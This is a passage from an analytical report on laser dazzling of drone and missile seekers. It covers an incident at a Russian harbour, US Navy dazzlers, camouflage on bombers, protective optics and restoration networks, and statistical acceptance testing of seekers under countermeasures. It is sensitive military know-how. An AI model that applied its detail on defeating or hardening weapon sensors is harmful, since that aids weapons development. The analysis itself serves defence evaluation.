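The film is therefore the main evidence, and it does not establish what the beams were for. Laser Wars plausibly identifies them as low-power dazzlers and reports that Russian forces appear to have used such lasers in the port since at least November 2025, but acknowledges that no public source has confirmed the type of laser. The crews might have used the beams partly to show the gunners where the drone was.

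### Why the drone got through

Laser Wars offers four explanations, all inferred from the footage and from general knowledge of the drone, which Militarnyi identifies as an FP-1 or FP-2 made by the Ukrainian company Fire Point.

The best-supported explanation is that the drone carried a thermal camera. Its video is black and white, and the ship's superstructure and machinery glow against the cooler water, as they would in an infrared image. A blue laser is outside the band such a camera detects and cannot saturate it. Other Ukrainian drones nearby also used thermal cameras. Euromaidan Press' *“Kinetic sanctions” in action* (2026) describes thermal footage from a naval drone that hit a tanker near Novorossiysk that month.

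But this explanation assumes that the drone's video and the film from the harbour show the same attack. Several drones took part in the raid, and the dispute over the ship's name shows how hard it is to match the two recordings. The drone may also have carried a second camera.

Alternatively, the drone may not have needed a live image. According to Laser Wars, it most likely flew to the satellite coordinates of the moored ship, in which case blinding the camera would have achieved nothing. Militarnyi's *Fire Point Introduces FP-2 Frontline Strike Drone* lends this some support, since it reports that Fire Point offers one version with autonomous guidance for stationary targets and another with manual radio control for moving ones.

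One reason for doubt is that the naval analysis site Covert Shores attributes much of the success of the FP-1 and FP-2 to a Starlink satellite link, through which a pilot steers the drone in the final phase. The drone's video also suggests that the link was working, because a recording stored on board would probably not have survived the impact. However, a pilot may have used the link only to watch.

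Fog could have weakened the beams. When visibility is 10 kilometres, about two thirds of visible light gets through 1 kilometre of air. When visibility is 1 kilometre, the usual upper limit for fog, only about 2% does. Over 200 metres in the same fog, 46% gets through, so fog protects a drone much less near the end of its flight. Nobody has published the visibility in the harbour that night. The beams' brightness on film does not show how much light reached a drone, because a camera at the side records only light that the air has scattered out of the beam.

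The last explanation is lack of time. A crew has to find a small drone in the dark, follow it and keep the beam on its lens. The beams in the film sweep, so the camera may have received flashes at most. Dazzling the camera late in the approach might not have prevented a hit either. The Pytlivyi is 123 metres long, so a drone approaching from the side and heading for its middle could drift 7 degrees off course from 500 metres away and still hit. At an assumed speed of 50 metres per second, it would cover that distance in 10 seconds.

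The explanations are compatible, except that the type of camera does not matter if the drone flew to coordinates. There is no public report that the drone ran a learned recogniser, so the case cannot show how one responds to dazzle. It is better evidence that a defender can direct its effort at a sensor the weapon lacks or does not use.

### Shipboard dazzlers and their missing combat record

The US Navy has deployed dazzlers for longer and described them more openly. Its Optical Dazzling Interdictor, Navy (ODIN), built to blind drones' sensors, entered service in 2020. The official article *Navy’s Directed Energy Systems Integration Lab to Train Sailors on Laser Weapons* (McMahon, 2026) reports that the Navy has eight units, seven of them on ships. The eighth came from the destroyer USS Kidd, which is undergoing maintenance, and is now at a new training school in California.

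The article gives no combat results. An engineer at the school says that the systems "have proven themselves important in a tactical environment", which could refer to dazzling or to observation, since ODIN also has cameras and a telescope that sailors use to watch distant objects. A ship could therefore use ODIN every day without firing the laser. McMahon reports that following a target is among the harder skills to learn, because a distant object appears as a single pixel on the operator's screen.

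Published accounts disagree about ODIN's power. Defense One (2024) puts it at 30 kilowatts, but Shephard Media's *ODIN dazzler destined for more destroyers* reports that the Navy refuses to state the power and that budget documents describe the laser as low-power. Low power fits ODIN's purpose better, since 30 kilowatts would be half the power of HELIOS, the Navy's shipboard laser for burning drones. Army Recognition describes ODIN as an infrared dazzler that overloads both ordinary and infrared cameras, but does not specify which infrared cameras it can affect.

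In *These American Destroyers Are Equipped With Laser Weapons*, Ellis-Jones (2026) writes that ODIN is meant to confuse the seekers of incoming weapons, including imaging infrared ones. Two destroyers with ODIN were supporting operations against Iran in May 2026. A Navy official declined to tell Ellis-Jones whether the ships had used their lasers against Iranian forces.

Laser Wars' *The Laser Weapon Quietly Watching Over the US Strikes on Iran* identifies the ODIN laser dazzler in photographs of USS Spruance firing a cruise missile on 28 February. The Pentagon would not say whether the ship had used it. The Spruance shot down seven drones during a deployment to the Red Sea in 2024, but it is unclear whether ODIN contributed. Even a complete list of drones shot down could miss a successful dazzle, because a blinded drone might fly past the ship and crash out of sight.

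*Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy's top officer, Daryl Caudle, wrote in September 2026 that "the question is no longer whether these systems work". The remark was part of an order to field high-energy lasers quickly. Those lasers destroy a drone by heating it, so their success would not show whether a recogniser can work through glare.

Many other reported uses of dazzlers involve people, who may look away from a painful light, as recognisers do not. Protothema's *Russian warships acquire new “blinding” weapon (video)* (2019) describes a flashing light on two Russian frigates designed to disrupt enemy soldiers' eyesight. Laser Wars lists Chinese lasers aimed at military aircraft and a Russian ship that directed lasers at British pilots in November 2025.

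### Pilots, coordinates and onboard recognition

To interpret a dazzle report, an analyst needs to know what was using the image. Public descriptions often leave this out, and the word "autonomous" adds to the ambiguity because it can mean either that a drone recognises its target or that it flies to stored coordinates without using imagery. Militarnyi's description of the autonomous FP-2 fits either meaning.

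The evidence for human pilots is clearer. Odessa Journal reports that FP-2 operators can select targets and change course during flight. In May 2026, a Fire Point drone under real-time control caught up with a moving Russian patrol ship in the Caspian Sea and hit it, according to Militarnyi's *USF Strikes Russian Patrol Ship Svetlyak in Caspian Sea* (2026). Russia has fitted some of its Shahed-type attack drones with thermal cameras and radio links, which also suggests that a person watches the camera feed.

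Image matching is well established in some cruise missiles. TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) explains that these seekers compare their images with a stored library of targets. Ukraine has the British-French Storm Shadow, which has an imaging infrared seeker, and reportedly a version of its own Neptune missile with a similar seeker. Image matching can use classical algorithms, so these missiles do not necessarily use a neural network. The article also says that AI-driven targeting was emerging on the battlefield in Ukraine, but it does not name a drone that used it.

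Manufacturers sell target tracking and recognition products for smaller drones. Teledyne FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones* advertises software that can take over from the pilot and track the target until the end of the flight. The company says that contrast and template trackers are vulnerable when something hides the target or the viewing angle changes, and offers a method that identifies the target again afterwards. Another Teledyne FLIR product recognises targets in thermal and visible images, and All About Industries' *Thermal Camera Target Recognition And AI-Based Autonomous Flight Control* describes its use in a long-range drone still under development. These pages show that the technology is for sale, but not that it has flown in combat or withstands dazzle.

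| Weapon or product | What steers the last stretch | What a dazzler would test |
|---|---|---|
| FP-1 or FP-2 with a live link | A pilot watching video | The camera and the pilot |
| FP-2, autonomous version | Unspecified; possibly stored coordinates | Possibly nothing |
| Shahed-type drone with thermal camera and radio link | Probably an operator | The thermal camera and the operator |
| Storm Shadow | Infrared image matching | The seeker and its matching software |
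| Drone with target-lock software | An onboard tracker, after handover from a pilot | The pilot before the handover, the tracker after it |

The last row shows why a report needs to give the timing of the glare as well as the type of weapon, because two different failures would both look from outside like a drone that missed. Glare before the handover may stop the pilot from marking the target at all, while glare a few seconds later tests whether the software can hold a target it has already stored.

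### Tyres, silhouettes and dummies

Altering a target's appearance leaves clearer evidence than a dazzler does, because satellites can photograph the result. In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base. DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers at the Arctic base at Olenya.

Russia has not explained the tyres on its aircraft, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* Business Insider reported that some observers thought they were shields against drones. The claim that they are meant to deceive rests largely on a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. She said at a public discussion in September 2024 that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

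Moore described a picture of a plane from above to illustrate why users need to retrain their models quickly. TWZ treats the remark as confirmation that Russia wanted to confuse missile seekers, but it would apply equally to software that searches satellite images for aircraft. Moore gave no failure rate and named no model or weapon.

The missile explanation also fits the choice of bases poorly. Olenya is far beyond the range of a Storm Shadow launched from Ukraine. Long-range drones can reach it, but when the tyres first appeared, TWZ wrote that there was "no proof" that Ukraine's drones used this kind of homing. Russia may have prepared for a future threat, copied a measure from one base to another or wanted some physical protection as well.

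Tyres may not prevent recognition, because they cover little of the aircraft. If each tyre is 0.7 metres across, 40 of them cover about 15 square metres, or roughly 5% of a Tu-95's wing. Their effect may be larger than this figure suggests, because in TNO's experiments with hidden pixels, small scattered marks hurt recognition more than a solid block did. In the infrared, tyres could also break up the wing's outline if they are warmer or cooler than the metal. But a network trained on pictures of bombers with tyres might learn to ignore them, or even use them to recognise the bombers. Moore's main concern was that retraining might take six months, while the enemy could change the disguise in a day.

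Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2. TWZ reports a painted submarine at a naval base and new paint schemes on warships that may serve the same purpose. A flat silhouette might match a template in a visible image taken from above. But it has no height and, in a thermal image, no warm engines, so fooling a visible-light sensor would not mean fooling a thermal one.

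Physical dummies can imitate more of these features. Both sides in Ukraine have used decoys, and TWZ considers Ukraine the more prolific user. It does not report how many weapons the decoys attracted or how the attackers chose their targets. David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 fighter would not be enough, because advanced algorithms would dismiss a crude imitation. He wanted decoys that also copy an aircraft's signature and the activity around it. He was judging future needs and cited no test results.

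A burnt-out dummy shows that somebody or something chose to attack it, but not whether an algorithm was fooled. In a typical attack, a reconnaissance drone films an object, a person identifies it as a vehicle, and a pilot flies a second drone to the spot. The dummy has then fooled the person. If the second drone's software only tracked the box the pilot had drawn around the dummy, it worked as intended. Evidence about an algorithm would require a weapon that selected the dummy by itself, preferably with a real vehicle also in view, and a record of the scores it gave to both. None of the public reports on tyres, silhouettes or dummies includes such a record.

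### Which engagements leave a record

The company that makes the FP-1 and FP-2 drones told Janes (2026) in June that Ukraine was carrying out 5 to 20 strikes a day with them and sometimes with its FP-5 cruise missile. That is 150 to 600 strikes a month, and the harbour film shows one of them. Nobody outside the Russian forces knows how many other drones encountered blue beams, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

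A published video of a hit is nearly as likely with a good dazzler as with a poor one, because Ukraine can choose which flights to show. If beams had met 100 drones and stopped 80, Ukraine would still have had up to 20 flights to choose from, compared with up to 90 if the beams had stopped only 10. Single failures are also weak evidence against air-defence missiles. In the April strike, the frigate fired missiles at the approaching drone and failed to stop it, which does not show that such missiles do not work.

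Winners usually publish their own successes, but the May film is a partial exception. Militarnyi reports that the Russians filmed it themselves, and it became public through a channel that follows the war. Such leaks reduce the bias a little, but people are still more likely to share footage of an explosion than of a drone that misses.

Russian claims of success have the opposite bias. DW reported that a deputy prime minister claimed in 2022 that a laser had shot down a Ukrainian drone at 5 kilometres, while the Pentagon said it had nothing to confirm the use of laser weapons in Ukraine. Defence Blog's *Russian forces use Chinese-made laser to counter drones* (2026) reports that a pro-Kremlin channel released footage in January 2026 of a Chinese-made laser engaging a drone. *Russia shows for the first time the work of a Laser system* quotes another Russian official as saying that lasers of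 4 to 90 kilowatts protect important infrastructure. These are destructive weapons, and footage of a burning drone is convincing. A dazzled drone that crashes into the sea looks much like one with a failed engine or a jammed radio, so even the defenders may not know that the laser worked.

Ukraine may hold the missing evidence of whether Russian lasers work against its drones. A drone that sends live video also sends the frames in which glare covers the target, until it crashes or flies past. Ukraine has little reason to publish this footage, because Russia could learn from it which of its lasers had worked.

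## Tests of protective optics, filters and image restoration

Designers can protect a camera against laser light at several points between the front of the lens and the recogniser. Some measures mainly prevent permanent damage, while others preserve information about the scene. Developers seldom test either kind with a recogniser, so most published results are measurements of light levels or image quality.

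### Wavelength filters

The obvious protection is a filter that blocks the laser's wavelength and passes the rest of the band. The filter also blocks scene light at that wavelength, and its designer has to know the wavelength in advance.

*Non-linear laser dazzling an off-band filtered mid-infrared imager* (2024) describes a test at Belgium's Royal Military Academy in which two filters did not stop a laser from dazzling an MWIR imager, even though the laser's wavelength lay outside both passbands. The continuous laser had a wavelength of 4.57 micrometres and a power of about 300 milliwatts. The filters sat in a wheel between the telescope and the detector, and the team recorded images at four integration times, with and without each filter. Dazzle was stronger through the filter whose passband was closer to the laser's wavelength.

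The title calls the effect non-linear, but laser light leaking through the filter could also contribute, because no filter blocks light completely. In the visible-light camera modelled earlier, perfect focusing makes the centre of the spot about 2.6 million times as intense as the incoming beam. Even with a filter that passes only a millionth of the laser light, a beam of about 0.8 microwatts per square centimetre would saturate the central pixel. Leaked light increases in proportion to laser power, so measurements at several powers below saturation would help to distinguish a leak from a non-linear effect.

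Ritt and Eberle, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, tested a filter that adapts to the laser. A grating spreads the light from each point of the scene into a spectrum, which falls on an array of tiny mirrors. When a control camera detects laser light on some of the mirrors, those mirrors tilt and send it out of the optical path. A second grating then recombines the remaining colours. This removes one narrow range of wavelengths from one part of the picture and weakens the laser by a factor of about 35,000.

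The optics pass only 26% of the light from the scene, and the mirrors take tens of milliseconds to react, so a short pulse would get through. Tilting more mirrors clears a larger area but lowers its contrast and distorts its colours. In the laboratory, Ritt and Eberle tried tilting different numbers of mirrors at each laser level and reported the best result. A camera in use would have to set the number without this comparison, so it might do worse.

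In a field trial with a 2.7-milliwatt red laser 73 metres away, the filter raised structural similarity to the clean image by a third. A person standing close to the laser became visible again.

### Separate spectral channels

Another Fraunhofer sensor splits visible light into blue, green and red channels, each with its own detector array, so a laser of a single wavelength should dazzle only one of them. Ordinary three-sensor colour cameras work the same way, but their channels overlap too much to prevent an intense laser from saturating all three, according to Ritt, Schwarz and Eberle (2018) in *Preventing image information loss of imaging sensors in case of laser dazzle*. The Fraunhofer sensor uses steeper filters, which weaken light from outside each channel's band by a factor of about a million. Software averages the three images, leaving out pixels that the laser has saturated.

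In Ritt and Eberle's triangle test of this sensor, the laser noticeably affected only the smallest triangles. The lowest structural similarity was 0.82 with a yellow-green laser and 0.88 with a red one. The sensor therefore preserved most of the shapes, but it requires three detector arrays and more complex optics, and the combined image loses its colour.

The test did not find the sensor's limit because the laser was too weak to saturate the channels outside its band. Ritt and Eberle acknowledge that several lasers of different wavelengths could dazzle more than one channel at once. They could not measure the protection by counting saturated pixels, because the software removes those pixels from the output.

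The repaired area can look darker than its surroundings because it combines two channels instead of three. Template matching still worked on high-contrast triangles, but a neural network might respond to the edge of the dark patch. Similarly, in infrared detectors that combine MWIR and LWIR images, a laser in one band leaves the other usable, but a network always trained on both may still fail when one is dazzled.

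### Phase masks

A phase mask is a transparent plate of varying thickness at the lens. It absorbs little light but spreads the image of each point over many pixels. This lowers the peak intensity of the laser spot and protects the sensor from damage. The mask also blurs the scene, so software has to sharpen the image.

*Learning to See Through Dazzle* (Peng, Fleet and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed mask that cuts the laser's peak to a thousandth. A laser that would otherwise reach a million times the saturation level still reaches a thousand times that level with the mask. The mask can therefore protect the sensor, but it leaves a saturated area for the restoration software to fill in.

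Their software, SGAN, has a sharpening step between two generative adversarial networks. Each has a generator that produces images and a second network trained to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic results. The team trained SGAN on 10,000 photographs with simulated laser light. They compared three versions of it with 11 other restoration methods, first on 7,000 simulated images, made from 1,000 scenes at seven laser strengths, and then on a laboratory bench.

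The table shows the three versions and one of the other methods. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, rises as the squared difference from the clean image falls.

| Restoration network | PSNR, simulation | PSNR, bench | Structural similarity, simulation | Structural similarity, bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGAN-F | 27.67 | 22.13 | 0.869 | 0.641 |
| SGAN-E | 26.71 | 24.80 | 0.865 | 0.670 |
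| SGAN-B | 24.77 | 26.03 | 0.798 | 0.795 |
| DeepWiener | 22.73 | 23.99 | 0.739 | 0.727 |

SGAN-F ranked first of the four in simulation but last on the bench. Its restored bench images contained ghost patterns from the laser, which the team attributes to reflections inside the lens that the simulation did not include. This shows that good results in simulation may not carry over to a real lens, but the bench test used only one scene, photographed with and without the laser, so the ranking might differ for other scenes.

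In 2025, Peng and colleagues designed the mask and the restoration network together, in a system called NeuSee. They trained it on 100,000 photographs with simulated lasers of any visible colour, and added lens flare to the simulation. In the first stage, one network shaped the mask while another learned to restore the images. This stage rewarded a weaker laser spot, good transmission of scene light and realistic restored images. In the second, the team froze the mask and trained only the restoration network, also rewarding it for matching the clean photograph.

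The tests of NeuSee used 7,000 simulated images with laser peaks of up to a million times the saturation level. Restored image quality, measured by the absolute difference from the clean image, was on average 10.1% better than with the older mask. The paper is inconsistent about how much more strongly the new mask suppresses the laser than the old one, giving a factor of 5 in the text and 100 in a figure caption.

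All the reported results come from simulation, and the team did not run a target detector on the restored images. They also shrank the training images from 2,048 to 256 pixels on each side to save computing time. An aircraft 9 pixels wide would shrink to about one pixel, so the results provide little evidence about small targets.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Wavefront coding for laser protection of electro-optical imaging systems*, tested a real plastic mask with a pulsed green laser at distances of 18 to 76 metres. The mask cut the peak of the laser spot by a factor of 5.6 at the shortest distance and 30.3 at the longest. The laser energy needed to damage the sensor rose by similar factors, 4.7 and 33. A single short-range test would have understated the protection at longer range.

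Deliberate defocus works in much the same way. In *Laser Protection via Jointly Learned Defocus and Image Reconstruction*, Meyer, Henrichsen and colleagues (2025) placed a patterned aperture in an unfocused camera and restored the image with software. Destructive tests suggested the sensor could tolerate about a thousand times as much laser radiation. In *Enhancing sensor resilience to laser damage across wavelengths through off-focus imaging*, Dippon, Limbach and colleagues (2025) describe an embedded version that runs in near real time. A second camera records sharp images of the same scenes for further training.

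A phase mask spreads light from the target in the same pattern as light from the laser. If the target is beside the laser, some of its light reaches unsaturated pixels, and software may recover its shape from them. Recovery is harder when a small target is directly behind the laser spot, because the two patterns coincide and the laser hides most of the target's light. This happens with DIRCM because the beam comes from the target itself.

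### Shorter exposure

Shortening the camera's exposure time requires no new optics. In a 2019 experiment reported in *Mitigation of laser dazzle effects on a mid-wave infrared thermal imager*, it shrank the dazzle pattern of a continuous laser but probably also reduced background contrast.

In the earlier example, the target without haze adds 100 electrons per pixel, about three times the noise. With a tenth of the exposure, it adds only 10 electrons, about 0.7 times the noise. A faint target could therefore be lost in noise even if the dazzle spot shrinks enough to uncover it.

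The imager in the 2019 experiment recorded 100 frames per second, or 25 at each of its four exposures if that rate covers all of them. A recogniser could in principle use the short exposures near the laser and the long ones elsewhere, but it would have to cope with images of different brightness and noise, and with fewer frames at each setting. Results from Muller and colleagues suggest that shorter exposures may not help against a pulsed laser.

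### Software that detects interference

Detection software can signal the tracker to stop updating its template and coast, but it does not repair the image. The coasting tracker described earlier has no alarm designed for lasers.

Solanki and colleagues combined statistical and geometric features to detect the fixed laser patterns that had disrupted object recognition in their tests. Simple image filters and colour analysis could find the obvious patterns, but subtler ones required the geometric features. The software ran in real time on a compact computer and was more than 90% accurate, according to Vanderbilt University's summary.

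The summary does not report missed interference and false alarms separately, though both rates matter for a tracker. Suppose the software correctly classifies 90% of dazzled frames and 90% of clean ones, and 10 frames in 1,000 are dazzled. It would then raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. A tracker that coasted at every alarm would ignore about a tenth of its good images. Requiring alarms in several consecutive frames would remove many false ones but delay the response.

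The software in *Laser Guard* (2025) filtered out about 70–75% of laser-altered images of street signs and 80% of those of other objects. It took an average of 24 milliseconds to detect laser spots and 57 milliseconds, or almost two frames at 30 frames per second, to detect beams. The tests used visible-light images of everyday objects, so the accuracy and the features may not carry over to a single infrared band, which has no colour to analyse.

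### Networks that restore the image

Restoration networks produce the most convincing pictures, so their results need the most care. The network can use what the sensor recorded where haze or blur has weakened the image, but in a saturated area it has to infer the missing content from the surroundings and its training images. A generative network fills the gap with something plausible, such as an empty road where a tank stands or a vehicle where there is none.

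An average quality score can miss the erasure of a small target. Suppose a restored image of 256 by 256 pixels has an average error of 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A target of 8 by 8 pixels covers about 0.1% of the image. If it differs from its background by 0.5, erasing it raises the average error by only about 0.0005, or about 1%. A network with 10.1% lower error elsewhere in the image could therefore erase the target and still score about 9% better than a network that preserved it.

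The same problem affects the tests of the plastic mask. Liu and colleagues report an average PSNR of 24.49 decibels without the laser and 24.28 with it, although the laser spot had destroyed part of the image. They explain that their network "can generate realistic details" from neighbouring pixels, and describe restored clothing buttons and the shapes of text, but such details help a viewer only if they match the scene.

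Their test may also have made the network look better at this than it is. The team cut 3,200 shifted samples from 800 image pairs, then divided the samples into training, validation and test sets. Unless they kept all the samples from each photograph in the same set, the network could have seen details during training that were hidden in the test samples.

Work on other kinds of image damage shows that restoration can either help or harm a detector. *REVIVE* (2026) examines vandalised cameras on driverless cars. A YOLOv8 detector had a recall of 0.588 without restoration, which fell to 0.214 after one fast clean-up filter. With a matching reference image, the restoration system raised recall to 0.967, but a weapon approaching a new target would rarely have such an image.

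*Rethinking Satellite Image Restoration for Onboard AI* (2026) reported a better result. Simulated raw satellite images lowered a detector's mAP50 by 8.6% and its precision by 22.8%, and restoration recovered almost all of the loss. The team trained a separate detector on each kind of image, so an existing detector that had not learned from restored images might do worse on them.

*Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) uses images with haze and low light to analyse why joining a restoration network to a detector can cause trouble. It examines how strongly each network can amplify a small change in its input. If the restoration network amplifies a change by up to 5 times and the detector by up to 4, together they can amplify it by up to 20 times. Small flickers in a dazzled image could then cause large changes in the detector's scores.

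Military researchers are also interested in restoring laser-dazzled images. *Laser interference image inpainting with global semantic perception* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that fills in the areas hidden by laser spots. Some of the team work at China's National University of Defense Technology.

### A test for invented and erased targets

A tester can detect content invented by a restoration network by recording each scene twice under the same laser light, once with the target and once without it. If the saturated area hides the target completely, the two recordings differ only in noise, and no software can reliably tell them apart. The network may then restore a tank in both recordings, which is wrong for the empty scene, or bare ground in both, which is wrong for the scene with the tank. A test that used only recordings with the target would miss the first error.

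The test should also include scenes in which the laser covers only part of the target or adds haze without saturation, because these frames still contain information that restoration can use. Some targets should be in unusual places, where a network that relies on typical scenes will tend to erase them. Saving a map of the saturated pixels with each frame would show whether a detection depends on recorded light or on content that the network added.

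### Testing the protected system as a whole

A mask, a restoration network and a detector can each perform well in separate tests but poorly together. The tester has to run the complete system with and without the laser, and compare it with the unprotected camera in both conditions. The runs without the laser matter because a mask or filter degrades every image, while dazzle may be rare. A detector trained on ordinary images should also be trained on images from the protected camera, because otherwise the test cannot separate the effect of the laser from that of unfamiliar blur.

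A centroid tracker should process the same frames, since protection may affect it differently. Restoration that removes the laser spot could help a neural detector to find the target's shape, but it also removes the bright point that a centroid tracker would use for home-on-jam. If the restored image shows no target either, the seeker has lost both cues.

Each processing step also adds delay. Liu and colleagues' restoration method took about 50 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, not counting detection. If the target moves across the image at 200 pixels per second, it has moved 10 pixels by the time the restored image is ready. Tests on stored frames don't reveal this error, so in the final test the protected seeker has to steer while a real laser shines into its optics.

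## Turning the test evidence into an acceptance decision

Before an armed force accepts a seeker with a learned recogniser, it needs to know how often the weapon will hit its target when an opponent uses lasers, flares or decoys. No single kind of test can show this. Optical models and bench measurements show how much of the image a beam hides. Tests on stored frames show how the recogniser responds to such images, but per-frame scores do not predict whether the weapon will hit. Simulated engagements produce miss distances, and physical trials show whether the simulation is realistic. Combat reports mainly suggest conditions the testers had not considered.

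A tester cannot simply pool these kinds of evidence, because they measure different things. Adding 1,000 simulated runs to 20 physical ones does not make 1,020 trials of the weapon, because one error in the simulation can affect all 1,000.

### Why random sampling misleads

The simplest acceptance test is to run the weapon a fixed number of times in randomly chosen conditions and accept it if it never fails. A weapon with a true success rate of 95% would pass 59 such trials with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Therefore, 59 trials without a failure support a success rate of at least 95% at 95% confidence. With 58 trials, the probability is 5.1%, just above the 5% limit for that confidence level.

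If a recogniser fails whenever it is dazzled and never otherwise, and each test trial has a 2% chance of including dazzle, it will pass a 59-trial test that allows no failures with probability 0.98⁵⁹, or about 0.30. If the opponent then dazzles the seeker in 80% of engagements, the weapon's success rate is 20%.

More trials make the problem worse. The recogniser's true success rate in the sampled mix of conditions is 98%, which meets the requirement. A test of 1,000 trials can have up to 38 failures and still support a claim of 95% reliability at 95% confidence. The recogniser would fail about 20 times, so it would almost certainly pass. The statistics are correct for the tested mix of conditions, but the opponent chooses a different mix.

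The overall success rate R is a weighted average:

R = Σ w_c·R_c

Here R_c is the success rate in condition c, and w_c is the share of engagements in which that condition occurs. The tester can measure each R_c, but the opponent largely determines the weights. An opponent who always uses the most effective countermeasure available can reduce R to the lowest R_c.

### Separate results for each countermeasure

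The tester should report the success rate separately for each condition: no countermeasure, dazzle from beside the target, a DIRCM beam from the target, flares, and dummies. Combinations such as dazzle with flares should also be reported separately, because a recogniser that withstands each alone may not withstand both together.

At 59 trials per condition, the five single conditions take 295 trials. If the armed force accepts only weapons that pass in all five, it needs no extra trials to correct for running five tests. A weapon with a success rate below 95% in any one condition has less than a 5% chance of passing in that condition, so its chance of passing in all five is also below 5%.

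This rule would usually reject a good recogniser. One that succeeds 99% of the time in every condition has only about a 5% chance of completing all 295 trials without a failure. Allowing four failures in 181 trials per condition supports the same claim of 95% reliability and raises that recogniser's chance of passing in all five conditions to about 83%. But this takes 905 trials, far too many to run with live missiles, so most have to be simulated.

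### Varying the conditions and searching for failures

Each condition covers many situations, and the opponent can choose among those too. For dazzle, the tester should vary the beam's position, brightness and waveband, the target's size in the image, and the timing of the light. Three settings for each factor give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. One waveband setting can be far outside the sensor's range. If the recogniser fails under light the sensor cannot detect, something else in the test is causing the failure.

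*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) lists combinatorial testing, which systematically covers interactions between settings, among the methods for testing AI-enabled systems. Eleven well-chosen combinations include every pair of settings for any two of the five factors, but they may miss a failure that occurs only when three factors have particular settings.

A small set of test points is enough if performance changes smoothly between them, but a neural network's performance may not. The Department of Defense (2025) warns in its guidance on developmental testing of AI that conventional designed experiments tend to overestimate how predictable such systems are. Failures may be scattered throughout the range of conditions instead of lying at its edges. The department therefore expects testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, often with different methods.

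A tester can find where a recogniser starts to fail by changing one factor and holding the others fixed. Suppose the recogniser works at one brightness and fails at 10,000 times that brightness. The tester tries the midpoint of this range on a logarithmic scale, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Eight steps locate the threshold to within about 4%. Near the threshold, small differences between runs can change the result, so the tester should repeat each step and report the brightness at which the recogniser fails half the time.

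This search finds only one boundary. If the recogniser also fails in a narrow band of lower brightness, the eight steps may miss that band. Random test points are not much better at finding small pockets of failure. If a pocket fills 1% of the tested range, 59 random points have a 55% chance of missing it, and 299 points are needed for a 95% chance of finding it. An opponent who discovers the pocket could use it in every engagement.

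Search-based adversarial testing is more efficient because software uses the result of each run to choose the next, looking for conditions in which the recogniser does badly. The tester must exclude these runs from the success rate, since the software chose them for their difficulty. Automatic domain randomisation instead generates large numbers of varied scenes. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), it can require a lot of computing power, and experts have to set realistic ranges. If those ranges leave out strong glare, generating more scenes will not show how the recogniser responds to it.

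### Checking the simulation against physical runs

Both methods depend on a realistic simulation. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) sets the American rules for simulations that support operational tests, including hardware-in-the-loop tests. Accreditation is official approval of a simulation for a particular use, and it applies only to the range of conditions in which testers have validated the simulation.

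Physical runs must match the simulated ones closely enough to compare directly, and planners must justify the number of runs, normally by statistical analysis. They must not validate a simulation with the data they used to build, fit or train it. For a seeker under dazzle, a sound procedure is to record the simulation's prediction before each physical run.

A few physical runs can then limit how often the simulation could be wrong. Suppose the tester chooses 20 physical runs at random from the dazzle condition, and the simulation correctly predicts a hit or a miss in all of them. At 95% confidence, it could still be wrong in up to 14% of such runs. If the simulated success rate is 97%, the real one could therefore be as low as 83%, because every wrong prediction might be a simulated hit that is really a miss. With 59 correct predictions out of 59, the lower limit rises to 92%.

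Comparing only hits and misses wastes information. If the simulated tracker loses the target after three seconds and the real one after half a second, the simulation has a fault even if both weapons hit. Physical runs near the predicted failure boundary are especially good at exposing such faults. These runs should supplement the random ones, because they do not represent the condition as a whole.

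Running the simulation more times reduces random error but not constant error, such as the error from a lens model that scatters too little light. Hardware-in-the-loop tests also have constant errors, for instance when the projector cannot show a flare at full brightness. The 2024 manual requires estimates of both kinds of error.

The manual also restricts the use of simulations beyond the conditions covered by physical data. Testers may sometimes extrapolate from physical laws or other well-established knowledge if they understand the simulation's limits and quantify the uncertainty. A 2016 Department of Defense memorandum, which the manual replaced, called extrapolation "extremely dangerous" where the key physical effects differ significantly. For dazzle, the manual's exception could justify extrapolating the size of the glare, but not a neural network's response to it.

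### A classical tracker as a control

A high failure rate under dazzle may be the neural network's fault, or the laser may have removed information that any algorithm would need. Running a classical tracker on the same frames helps to distinguish these explanations. The tester should also run both algorithms on matching frames without the laser, because a tracker that loses the target in clear images is a poor control.

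Suppose the two algorithms process the same 100 dazzled recordings, with these results:

| | Classical tracker holds the target | Classical tracker loses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Network holds the target | 55 | 15 |
| Network loses the target | 5 | 25 |

The network loses the target in 30 recordings and the classical tracker in 40. If each algorithm had been tested on a separate set of 100 recordings, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time between equally good algorithms. When both are tested on the same recordings, the comparison depends only on the 20 in which one succeeded and the other failed. The network succeeded in 15 of these, and equally good algorithms would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time.

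The 25 shared failures suggest that the laser hid too much of the target. The five cases where only the network failed deserve a closer look, since the images evidently contained enough information for the simpler classical tracker. However, that tracker may have succeeded by homing on the laser, so the tester should check what it was following.

DoD Manual 5000.101 includes a related method, differential testing, which compares similar implementations and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. A centroid tracker and a neural network are not similar implementations, so disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. To determine that, the tester has to know the target's true position in every frame.

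For the final miss distance, each algorithm has to steer in its own runs, with the same starting conditions.

### What to score

Four measurements describe how an engagement went wrong and whether the error mattered.

| Measurement | What the tester records | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Time to loss of track | Time from the first light on the sensor until the aim point leaves the target and stays off it for longer than the tracker can coast | Leaving out runs in which the tracker never loses the target |
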